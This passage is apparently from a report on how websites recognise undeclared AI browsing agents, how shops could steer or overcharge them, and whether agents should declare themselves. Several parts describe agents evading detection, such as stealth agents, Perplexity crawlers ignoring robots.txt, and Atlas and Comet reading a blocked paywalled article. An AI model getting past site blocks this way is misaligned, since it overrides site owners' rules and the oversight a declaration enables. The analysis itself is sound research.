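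The researchers also tested 66 of the directions that sites publish in llms.txt, a file anyone can read. Including the direction modestly raised the share of answers that agreed with what the site wanted, from 50% to 57%. Telling the models to treat retrieved text as untrusted made them follow fewer directions overall, but including the direction still raised agreement by about seven points.

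## How well sites recognise agents that do not declare themselves

Some agents send the same name as ordinary Chrome. Chen and colleagues found that a program that does this avoids most of the refusals a declared agent meets, so many sites evidently check only the name. But sites also receive other signals, and how well an undeclared agent stays hidden depends on what a site can learn from them and how soon.

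How well a detector works also depends on what the bank wants to find out: whether the visitor is an agent, which product it is, or which model runs it.

### Four experiments

In 2026, four research groups recorded agents on websites and trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,383 visits to test sites by six agents, several older automation tools and people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents 30 times each through seven test pages and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. For FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 from 56 students. The agents and students had the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum.

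These three groups tried to identify the product, with "person" as one of the possible answers. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model instead, using 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon.

All four groups report F1 scores. For a given label, precision is the share of visits given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of visits deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two, and a score of 1 means no mistakes:

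```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The table shows average F1 for naming the product from different signals.

| Signals used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | – | – |
| Connection settings | 0.42 | 0.74 | – |
| Address and connection settings | 0.79 | – | – |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | – |
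| Browser properties | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | – | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Everything measured | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because each group tested a different set of visitors. For example, Kang and colleagues' averages for connection settings and headers include three crawlers that were very easy to recognise. Without those crawlers, the averages fall to about 0.64 and 0.70.

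### Signals that arrive before the first page

Network addresses are most useful for recognising hosted agents, but they do not work for all of them. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, 88% of the visits by ChatGPT's agent came from addresses that a reputation service listed as data centres. For the hosted versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, the figure was 2% or less, because those services send their traffic through home connections in the United States. A local agent uses its owner's address.

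Sites can also check a client's connection settings, such as the encryption methods it supports, which software can condense into a short code. Fayolle and colleagues saw 21 different codes. ChatGPT's agent always produced the same code, which no other tool shared, so the code alone was enough to identify it every time. Local agents that controlled Chrome produced the same codes as a person using Chrome.

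Using the address and connection settings together, the classifier correctly identified every hosted agent before the site sent anything. Almost all its remaining mistakes involved local agents and other software on the researchers' own machines.

That result may not hold on the open web, where many more programs share the same settings. A connection code may also reflect the machine more than the agent. Kang and colleagues found that their six agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed encryption methods, and they think the likely cause is the hardware each agent ran on. If so, a vendor that moved its agent to different servers could change the agent's connection code without changing the agent itself.

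Kang and colleagues found the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI nearly identical at this stage. Their classifier never identified Google's agent correctly from the connection settings or the headers. Yet all three agents sent a header containing "HeadlessChrome", so a site could have told immediately that the visitor was automated, but not which company's agent it was.

Fayolle and colleagues left ordinary chat assistants out of their experiment because these usually fetch pages with simple requests and don't run scripts, which makes them trivial to detect. Such an on-demand fetcher would still look like a program if it stopped declaring its name, but scrapers, uptime monitors and some auditors' scripts look like programs too. A bank that altered its page for every simple program would send the altered copy to all of them.

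### Browsers that resemble Chrome

Hosted agents tend to stand out once page scripts can read the browser's properties, because each vendor runs many copies of the same machine. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT's agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, a combination few home computers would have.

A local agent reports the properties of its owner's computer. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints when run on the same Mac. The classifier labelled all visits with that fingerprint as Atlas, because Atlas had produced it most often in the training data.

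*ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* (Cirlig and Abu Daula, 2025) also found that the two browsers, which have built-in agents and are based on Chromium, report practically the same names and version details as Chrome. Small differences remained. For example, Chrome offers web pages a list of Google's synthetic voices, which Atlas doesn't offer in the same way. Cirlig and Abu Daula, who work for the bot-detection company HUMAN, don't consider this a robust signal by itself.

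Sites can also recognise local agents by their side effects. When Atlas's agent takes control of a tab, the browser shows a small preview of the page and fetches the site's icon for the preview. The icon request includes the name "ChatGPT Atlas", even though the page request does not. When Comet's agent takes over a page, it adds a "Stop Comet Assistant" button that a script can look for.

Castle, which sells fraud detection, found another trace of Comet that is present whether or not the agent is active. A script that relied on this trace would correctly detect Comet but could not distinguish the agent from a person browsing by hand. If a bank used such a script to show agents an altered savings page, a saver using Comet without the agent would see the wrong rates.

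Castle could easily tell that software was controlling Browserbase's hosted browsers, but found nothing to connect them to Browserbase. All four agents Castle tested were detectable, but only OpenAI's declared itself.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

Behaviour separates agents from people, and from each other, better than any other signal in these experiments. None of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested typed like a student. ChatGPT's agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude for Chrome filled in each box directly, without keystrokes, unless the researchers told it to type. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, but their gaps between keystrokes averaged between 1 and 10 milliseconds and were much shorter and more regular than any student's.

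Scrolling also reflected how each agent reads a page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the item they needed, which suggests that they work from the page's code. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Comet scrolled down in short bursts, as a program would if it viewed one screenful at a time. The students generally scrolled for longer and less evenly, although ChatGPT's agent on average scrolled further than they did.

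The evidence about pointers is less consistent. Wang and colleagues saw only the jumps described earlier, but on one page Kang and colleagues recorded Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT producing pointer paths of more than 150 pixels. The two groups tested different versions and measured movement differently, so it isn't clear whether the agents had changed. Either way, a rule based on pointer movement could fail after an update.

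A site can use these signals only after the agent has done something. Wang and colleagues' classifier stopped improving after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, and after about one minute when it could also use browser properties. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier passed an F1 of 0.6 after three requests, mainly by using connection settings and headers. Loading a single page can generate three requests, because a browser requests each image and script separately.

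Kang and colleagues suggest that a site owner who wants to protect content could gain time by putting a harmless page in front of it and deciding what to send next after the visitor has gone through that page. A bank could use its front page this way before showing an altered table of rates.

Classifiers that recognise agents by behaviour alone depend heavily on familiar pages for their near-perfect scores. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the training and test data came from the same computers, so the classifier may partly have been recognising the computers.

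Kang and colleagues deliberately put unusual features in their pages, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Only two of the six agents clicked it. An ordinary savings page would have fewer features like this to help a site recognise an agent.

### Person or program

Many detectors in use have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors for *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Three of the four labelled between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers retrained detectors with "agent" as a third label, those detectors made no mistakes about agents.

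They relied on a clue from Playwright, the tool that controlled the browser, and not on how Claude reasons. A physical mouse produces a constant stream of small movements and scroll signals, and Playwright doesn't. The clue remained even when the researchers had the agent replay recorded human pointer movements. Many agents use Playwright or a similar tool, so the finding could apply widely.

But every agent session came from Claude using one tool for tasks such as filling in forms and reading articles, while the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. A classifier could have reached a perfect score partly by learning to tell those activities apart.

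A site can also ask visitors whether they are using AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, had browsing agents fill in a questionnaire that asked about AI assistance. Claude's agent named itself correctly 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. An agent can therefore reveal itself by answering honestly, though a bank would need a plausible reason to ask the question on a savings page.

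### What ordinary defences catch

Researchers can detect far more agents on their own test sites than common defences stop. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents to do their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identified itself. The other six finished their tasks, though FP-Agent recognised all six.

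Fayolle and colleagues tried a wider range of defences, including CAPTCHAs and a puzzle that makes mass visits require a lot of computation. Two local agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all of them when running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The modes that some agents offer to avoid detection often made them easier to detect, because these modes produced combinations of properties that real browsers don't have.

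Neither group tested the most expensive commercial products, which may do better. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that reliable detection of this kind needs large and varied data, which may favour companies that see a lot of web traffic. A bank working alone would probably find it harder than its CDN would.

Most of the agents in these studies ran as their vendors supply them, and few did much to avoid detection. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent designed to avoid detection. It evaded the detectors they tested, although the timing between its actions still differed from a person's.

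### Naming the model

A site that recognises an agent product can often tell which company made its model. Claude for Chrome, for instance, runs one of Anthropic's models. The model's maker is harder to identify for an agent such as Browser Use, which can run on models from many companies.

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that a site already knows its visitor is an agent. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, split between answering questions on Wikipedia and choosing products on Amazon, and recorded every click, scroll and key press with its timing. The same software drove the browser for every model. Their classifier relied mostly on timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

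The headline result, an F1 of 96%, is for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, which was unusually easy to recognise. The average F1 across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The F1 for Claude Opus 4.6 was between 66% and 75%.

These scores drop quickly when the conditions change:

| Difference between training and test | Average F1 | Guessing |
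|---|---|---|
| Same kind of task, site and driving software | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different set of tasks on the same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different site | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Different driving software, six models | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |

The last row matters most in practice because real visitors use many kinds of driving software. A classifier trained on one kind performed close to chance on the other. It had learned how a model behaves with particular driving software, which shapes the behaviour as much as the model does.

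This protects an agent less than it seems to, because a site can train its classifier on whatever software its visitors use. When the classifier was trained on examples from both kinds of software, its F1 recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81. The bank would also need examples only from its own website, so the poor results across sites wouldn't affect it. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their main data in about three days, paid $2,890 in fees for the commercial models, and could retrain the classifier in about three seconds.

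The classifier has more difficulty with new models. The researchers left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, which is a weak result. For Seed-2.0-Lite, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, because it tended to misidentify it as one of the models it was trained on.

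A site also needs a long visit to identify the model behind an agent. The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A saver's agent that reads one page produces almost none of these events.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two countermeasures, one that disrupted the agents' timing and one that standardised their instructions. Both made an existing classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on the changed behaviour restored most or all of its accuracy. Either countermeasure would therefore help an agent only until the site collected new examples and retrained its classifier.

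### Why a good detector can still be too risky

Even a classifier with an F1 near 1 and a low false alarm rate can mistake many people for agents, because the bank has far more human visitors than undeclared agents.

Suppose undeclared agents make 2% of the visits to the savings page. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of people. Out of 10,000 visits, 200 come from agents and 9,800 from people, so the detector flags 190 agents and 98 people:

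```
precision = 190 / (190 + 98) = 0.66
```

About a third of the altered pages would go to people. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of people, that would be about one person in the 9,800:

```
precision = 190 / (190 + 0.98) = 0.995
```

By the threshold worked out earlier, a bank that stands to lose 50 times what it gains from an altered page has to be correct for 98% of the visitors it flags. The first detector falls far short of that, and the second is accurate enough. With these numbers, the bank could tolerate one false alarm for about every 2,600 people.

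The result also depends on how common undeclared agents are. The next table keeps recall at 95%.

| Share of visits from undeclared agents | Precision with 1% false alarms | Precision with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16% | 95% |
| 2% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.96% |

A manipulative site can use the same detector more safely as agents become more common. But even if agents made a fifth of all visits, a 1% false alarm rate would still be too high for this bank.

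None of the experiments comes close to showing that a detector makes only one false alarm per 2,600 people. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes, but its test set, a fifth of their sessions, included only about 110 by people. By a common rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, which here is nearly 3%. The uncertainty is even larger because the same few dozen students supplied all the human sessions. The bank would need about 7,700 independent human sessions without a false alarm before it could rely on the detector.

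The other human samples were even narrower. Fayolle and colleagues used two of their own laptops. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 use a laptop belonging to the researchers. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might identify the machine, the F1 score for recognising people from connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

A bank's customers are also more varied than students or research participants. Some let a password manager fill in forms, and others move around the page with a keyboard or a screen reader. Any of these habits could lead a classifier that wasn't trained on it to label the customer as an agent.

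The bank could make its detector stricter and accept missing more agents. This helps only if false alarms fall faster than detections do. If the detector caught half of the agents instead of 95%, the bank could tolerate only one false alarm per 4,900 people, because it would have fewer correct detections to offset each false alarm.

### What a declaration adds

The value of a declaration to a manipulative bank is how much more it could gain with the declaration than by detection alone. The same invented numbers give a rough idea of the size. Of the bank's 10,000 visitors, 200 are agents. The bank gains 1 for each agent it misleads and loses 50 for each altered page that reaches someone else.

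When an agent fetches a single page from a local browser, the bank sees only the address, the connection settings and the headers, which look much like a customer's. A 1% false alarm rate is optimistic for this case, and even with that detector the bank would gain 190 and lose 4,900, so its best choice is to show everyone the ordinary page. If all 200 agents declared themselves, and the name was right 99.9% of the time, the bank would come out about 190 ahead, entirely because of the declarations.

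In a long interactive session, the bank can watch an agent fill in an application before deciding what to show next. If this reduced false alarms to 0.01%, which nobody has yet demonstrated, the bank would gain 190 and lose 49, a net gain of 141 without any declaration. A declaration would add only about 49 more.

Hosted agents fall between these cases. If a vendor's servers are as distinctive as those of ChatGPT's agent in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, a site may recognise the agent from its first request, so leaving out the name would hide little. An agent whose traffic comes from ordinary home connections has more to lose by declaring itself.

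When the deception is more serious, a declaration stays valuable however long the session lasts. If a regulated bank would lose 5,000 each time someone other than the target saw a false interest rate, a single such error would wipe out the gain from all 190 agents that the better detector catches. As in the earlier example, the bank would gain overall only by relying on a signed identity.

Detection from behaviour has another drawback for the bank. Browser Use types and scrolls the same way whether an auditor or a saver runs it on a laptop, so both would receive the same altered page. Requiring a signature would keep that auditor out.

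## Prices and results that vary by device, browser and location

Online shops could tell human visitors apart long before AI agents began visiting them. Researchers found that several used this ability to change prices or reorder search results. Their findings suggest what a shop might do once it knows that a visitor is an agent.

### Different prices and different lists

*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes price discrimination from steering. Price discrimination means showing two people different prices for the same item. Steering means showing them different items, or the same items in a different order, for the same search.

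In one example of price discrimination, a travel site quoted $565 for a hotel to two test browsers and $633, or 12% more, to a real customer who ran the same search at the same time.

Steering leaves each price alone. Suppose a search finds three hotels, at $120, $150 and $240. One visitor sees the cheapest first and another sees the dearest first. Both can book the $120 room, but people tend to buy from the top of a list, so the second visitor will probably spend more. Hannak and colleagues measure this with a score that counts the first price in full and divides each later price by the base-2 logarithm of its position:

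```
cheapest first = 120 + 150/log2(2) + 240/log2(3) = 421
dearest first  = 240 + 150/log2(2) + 120/log2(3) = 466
```

Dividing each list's score by the highest possible score gives 0.90 for the first list and 1 for the second. If one group of visitors keeps getting higher-scoring lists than another, the site is steering the first group towards expensive items.

Price discrimination isn't generally illegal in the United States, and shoppers happily accept some of it, such as student discounts and coupons.

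### What shopping sites did in 2014

Two press reports from 2012 prompted much of this research. According to The Conversation, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the office-supplies chain Staples charged different prices depending on a visitor's location, and that the travel site Orbitz showed more expensive hotels to Mac users. Orbitz dropped the practice after a month.

Such reports are hard to check because two people may see different prices when stock has changed, when their requests reached different data centres, or when the site is running a random test. To account for this, Hannak and colleagues recruited 300 people to run searches on 16 large American shopping and travel sites through a computer that the researchers controlled. For each search a participant made, that computer sent two identical searches at the same time, from the same address and with no cookies (the small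 files that sites use to remember a browser). As in the PARALLAX tests, the researchers counted only differences beyond the natural variation between duplicates.

The researchers found personalisation on nine of the 16 sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but where prices did differ, the participants paid more on average than the duplicates, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. They couldn't work out why these participants paid more. Neither browser nor operating system explained it.

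To find causes, the researchers created artificial visitors that differed in only one trait, again with a duplicate as a control. They tested login status, operating system, browser, and whether the visitor had a history of clicking on or booking options that were cheap or expensive.

| Site | Trait that mattered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logged in | About 5% of hotels differed in price, and were $12 cheaper on average |
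| Travelocity | Safari on an iPhone or iPad | About 5% of hotels were some $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Mobile browser | Different and more expensive products. On Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by 41 cents on average |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | Random group, stored in a cookie | Some groups saw expensive hotels nearer the top |
| Priceline | Earlier clicks and bookings | A different order, unrelated to price |

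Most of the tests found no effect, and several of the effects in the table favoured the customer. Orbitz confirmed that it and Cheaptickets offered members-only deals. Travelocity's discount is closer to what a site could do with an agent, because the page did not disclose that the price depended on the visitor's device.

Expedia showed different hotels to two identical copies of Chrome because it had put them in different random groups. A researcher who had compared one copy of Chrome with one copy of Firefox might well have blamed the browser for the difference. Expedia later confirmed that it ran extensive randomized tests on its users.

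The study sent every search from Boston, so it did not test for the location-based pricing reported at Staples. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) tested this with a browser extension that let volunteers check a product's price from several places. Over three months, it found prices that varied consistently between locations, on both well-known and obscure sites. All of these findings are more than ten years old, and sites may have changed their methods many times since. They show that some shops will change prices or search results based on a visitor's traits when they can, usually for a small share of products.

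### Browser names on their own

A later study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Intumwayase and Laperdrix (2023) tested in *UA-Radar* whether sites still use the user-agent string to decide what to send. They visited the home pages of 11,252 sites with three browsers, once under each browser's real name and once with the name replaced by "None". They repeated every visit so they could discard content that changes by itself.

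Before any scripts ran, the pages were the same under both names on every site. After the scripts had run, 955 sites (8.4%) differed, but only 158 of them looked different on screen. Advertising scripts caused 93% of the changes in content, mostly by accident. For instance, a script from Google's advertising system set a margin incorrectly when it didn't recognise the browser. On 67 sites some part of the page became unusable, sometimes because a script required a CAPTCHA.

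These findings are compatible with Hannak and colleagues' results. Intumwayase and Laperdrix looked at home pages, whereas the earlier study looked at search results and prices, where a shop has more to gain from changing what it shows. They never presented themselves as a phone, the trait that mattered at Home Depot and Travelocity. They also discarded any site where one of the 24 visits failed, which may have removed some sites that refuse unfamiliar names.

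The word "None" also gives a site very little to act on, since it doesn't indicate that the visitor is rich, in a hurry or a program acting for someone. An agent's name is much more informative, and the refusal rates reported by Chen and colleagues show that many sites act on it. The 2023 result is therefore little reassurance about how sites will treat agents.

### Surveillance pricing and its rules

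Shops now know more about their customers than their device and login. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses the term "surveillance pricing" for prices aimed at people based on data about them. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that supply or advise on pricing tools to explain how the tools work. Its staff's first findings, published in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), drew on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

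The staff described tools for setting prices, for sorting customers into groups, and for ranking products. Their examples are hypothetical. A shop might show a new parent more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. If a customer chose fast delivery for infant formula, the shop might infer that the customer is a rushed parent who cares less about price. A pharmacy might not offer its regular customers a discount because they would probably buy anyway.

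This is good evidence of what the tools can do, but it doesn't show how often shops use them this way. Some of the companies objected that their tools were not designed or used to set individual prices, and the staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to the release in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), accusing the outgoing majority of rushing it out for a press release. He soon became chairman and closed the public comment period less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025).

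Under Ferguson, the FTC returned to the subject on 19 August 2026 with *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The proposal applies where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. A shop that personalises such a price should clearly disclose that it has done so, on what basis, and with what types of data. The FTC considers failure to disclose this likely to be unfair or deceptive. It acknowledges that it lacks the power to ban personalised pricing outright and that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

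The proposal had not taken effect by September. The FTC extended the deadline for comments to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026) opened its own inquiry in March with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking, and earlier in September it asked when the FTC expected to finish. A New York law passed in 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

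The grocery delivery company Instacart is the clearest case of a regulator changing a company's behavior. FTC chairman Ferguson told senators that the agency opened an investigation after Instacart began a pricing experiment, and that the company then cancelled the experiment, according to WHIO-TV (2026). Ferguson was describing his own agency's success, so he may have overstated the investigation's part in the decision. Instacart also agreed in December 2025 to refund customers $60 million, but the FTC lists that settlement with its cases on hidden and surprise charges.

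Rules that rely on disclosure work poorly when an agent reads the page. The FTC reasons that customers who know about a personalised price can protect themselves, for example by browsing privately or going to another shop. But a customer who uses an agent learns of the notice only if the agent passes it on. The label on Time's advertisements has the same weakness.

The rules also may not cover a price based only on the agent. The FTC's proposal concerns prices set from a consumer's personal data. A shop that charged every visitor from ChatGPT an extra 5% could argue that it had used only the vendor's name and no data about any individual. The FTC could reply that customers still expect the listed price to be the same for everyone, and that hiding the surcharge misleads them.

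### How shopping agents choose

A shop that recognises an agent could also steer it without changing any prices. Whether that works depends on how agents respond to the layout of a page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this in a mock online shop. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and chose one for a customer who had stated no requirements. The experiment covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

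For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement. Because they assigned these features at random, a difference in how often the agent chose products with a given feature must come from that feature.

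They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score and a higher score makes it more likely to win. If a feature adds b to the score of a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability p, the new probability is:

```
new p = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)
```

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10% chance of selection therefore rises to 0.289/1.189, or 24.3%. The next table applies the same calculation to other features, also starting from 10%.

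| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models were less likely to choose an advertised product, by about as much as if its price had risen by 9% to 17%. The shop's endorsement helped a product much more than advertising hurt it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a product that gained the endorsement could more than double in price and still be chosen as often as before.

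These results give a shop a reason to send agents a different page. If it removed the "Sponsored" label from the agent's copy, GPT-4.1 would choose the product 10% of the time instead of 8%, which is a quarter more sales. Human visitors, and any regulator looking at the ordinary page, would still see the label. Adding "Overall Pick" only to the agent's copy would increase sales much more.

Steering by position is subtler because every statement on the page can stay true. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. A shop that sends everyone the same page has to pick one position for its most profitable product,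 but if it knew which model was visiting, it could use a different layout for each.

The vendor's name alone would often narrow down the model, but the shop would have to keep testing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference changed from the bottom row to the top row.

Product descriptions also affect what AI agents buy. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but the best one added 23.6 points. A shop that shows people and agents the same page would also have to consider how such a description reads to people.

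Users can partly counter these effects with instructions. Telling the agent to ignore position hardly helped, but also telling it to put price first made it much more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements. Some preference for position remained. The effects of rank and labels persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data without images, so a shop could steer an agent that reads a data feed as well as one that looks at pages.

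The experiment probably overstates how easily a shop could steer a leading agent today. The models date from 2025, and newer ones in the study made fewer basic mistakes than older ones. When one product was 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials, while GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper item about 9% of the time. The agents also couldn't open product pages or visit another shop, and real customers usually say more about what they want.

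### Which way an agent's price would move

If a shop did set a special price for agents, it could be higher or lower than the ordinary one. A textbook rule shows why. Let e be the percentage of sales that a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. If e is constant and greater than 1, the most profitable price is:

```
price = cost × e / (e − 1)
```

Take a hotel room that costs $80 to provide, with invented values of e:

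| What the hotel believes about the visitor | e | Best price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 3 | $120 |
| Busy or wealthy person who has delegated the booking | 2.5 | $133 |
| Agent that checks every rival | 5 | $100 |

Both beliefs about agents are plausible. Someone who pays for an agent and lets it do the booking may value time more than money, like the FTC staff's rushed parent. But an agent can compare twenty hotels without tiring, and the user may never see a hotel that isn't among the cheapest. The FTC's proposal lists a customer's likelihood of comparison shopping among the things businesses may try to infer from personal data.

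Travel sites' past treatment of Apple users suggests that no one can confidently predict whether a given device will lead to higher or lower prices. Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels in 2012, presumably because it expected them to spend more. Two years later, Travelocity gave iPhone and iPad users lower prices. Hannak and colleagues suggest that it wanted to attract mobile customers, whom travel companies saw as a growing market.

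Allouah and colleagues' estimates give some support to the higher price. Without instructions about price, their three agents had values of e between 1.6 and 2.2, broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. An agent becomes more sensitive to price when its user asks for a low one, but the hotel can't see that request. The name "ChatGPT" covers users who ask for a low price and users who don't, so a hotel that set one price for all of them would be guessing at the mix. It could learn more from the agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent sorted the rooms by price.

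A hotel facing a comparison shopper has options besides a real discount. It could quote agents a low price and add fees at checkout. It could also withhold its prices from agents, as in Nottingham's example, to avoid the comparison. A low price for agents therefore benefits the user only if the user actually pays that price.

These studies don't show whether any shop already charges agents different prices than people. Hannak and colleagues tested human and simulated shoppers, and Allouah and colleagues built their own shop. Chen and colleagues tested real sites, but their program would usually miss a single changed price. Hannak and colleagues' method could answer the question if someone used it to test whether prices change with an agent's identity, ideally with a vendor's real agent.

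## Arguments for declaring and for appearing as an ordinary browser

If a shop can raise prices or reorder its products for agents, an agent might serve its user better by passing as an ordinary copy of Chrome. Site owners, CDNs and some researchers argue that it should declare itself anyway, partly for the user's benefit. Perplexity, which makes a search engine and the Comet browser, has been involved in the two best-known disputes about this, one with Cloudflare and one with Amazon.

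### What a declaration makes possible

The most practical argument for declaring is that it helps sites manage load. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) points out that even beneficial tools can overwhelm websites or break their rules when people use them at scale. A site that can tell which requests come from one vendor can slow that vendor down. If those requests look like Chrome's, the site may have to show everyone a CAPTCHA.

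A declaration also gives the site someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. Alan Chan and colleagues argue more broadly in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that after an AI system causes an incident, it may be unclear whom to investigate or who can shut the system down. They propose an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. A bank could then report one runaway session without blocking the vendor's other users. It could also use the identifier to serve an altered page to that session alone.

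Cloudflare argues for declaring mainly on the grounds that bots should respect site owners' wishes. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues list what Cloudflare expects of an honest bot. It should identify itself by its own name and by either published IP addresses or a signature, and it should provide contact details. It should obey robots.txt and never try to get around a block. Its vendor should run a separate bot for each purpose.

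A site can block only the visitors it can recognise. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes a test with a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet retrieved the full text. The same companies' ordinary chat products replied that they couldn't because the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

Charging for access also requires a site to identify its visitors. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to a report by The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). An agent that passes as a person avoids the fee.

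Users are most drawn to the argument that an agent can gain access to sites by proving its identity. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* calls for verifiable identity because a site that trusts names must also admit impostors. When sites refused pages to researchers who had copied the name of Anthropic's fetcher, the real fetcher retrieved most of those pages. But a site still has to decide how to treat an agent it has verified. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares identity to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't settle whether to open the door.

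### What an ordinary request protects

The argument for appearing as an ordinary browser starts from the idea that an agent is its user's browser. When a person asks a question and a program opens one page to answer it, the program is doing what the person would otherwise do by hand. On this view, the site's visitor is still the person, who has chosen a different tool, and the site has no more right to know about that tool than about a browser extension that enlarges text.

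The HTTP standard applies the term "user agent" to any program that starts a request, including browsers and crawlers, so the term doesn't settle whether an AI agent should declare itself. Agents also differ from browsers in ways that weaken the comparison. A browser displays the page to its user, while an agent may show only a summary, so a publisher can lose the advertising income and direct contact that come with a reader's visit. An agent also makes choices, and if one vendor's model misreads a table of fees, thousands of customers may make the same mistake.

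The practical arguments for appearing as an ordinary browser are easier to support. Sites refuse agents that declare themselves more often than agents that identify as Chrome, and a site can't knowingly send agents an altered page unless it recognises them as agents.

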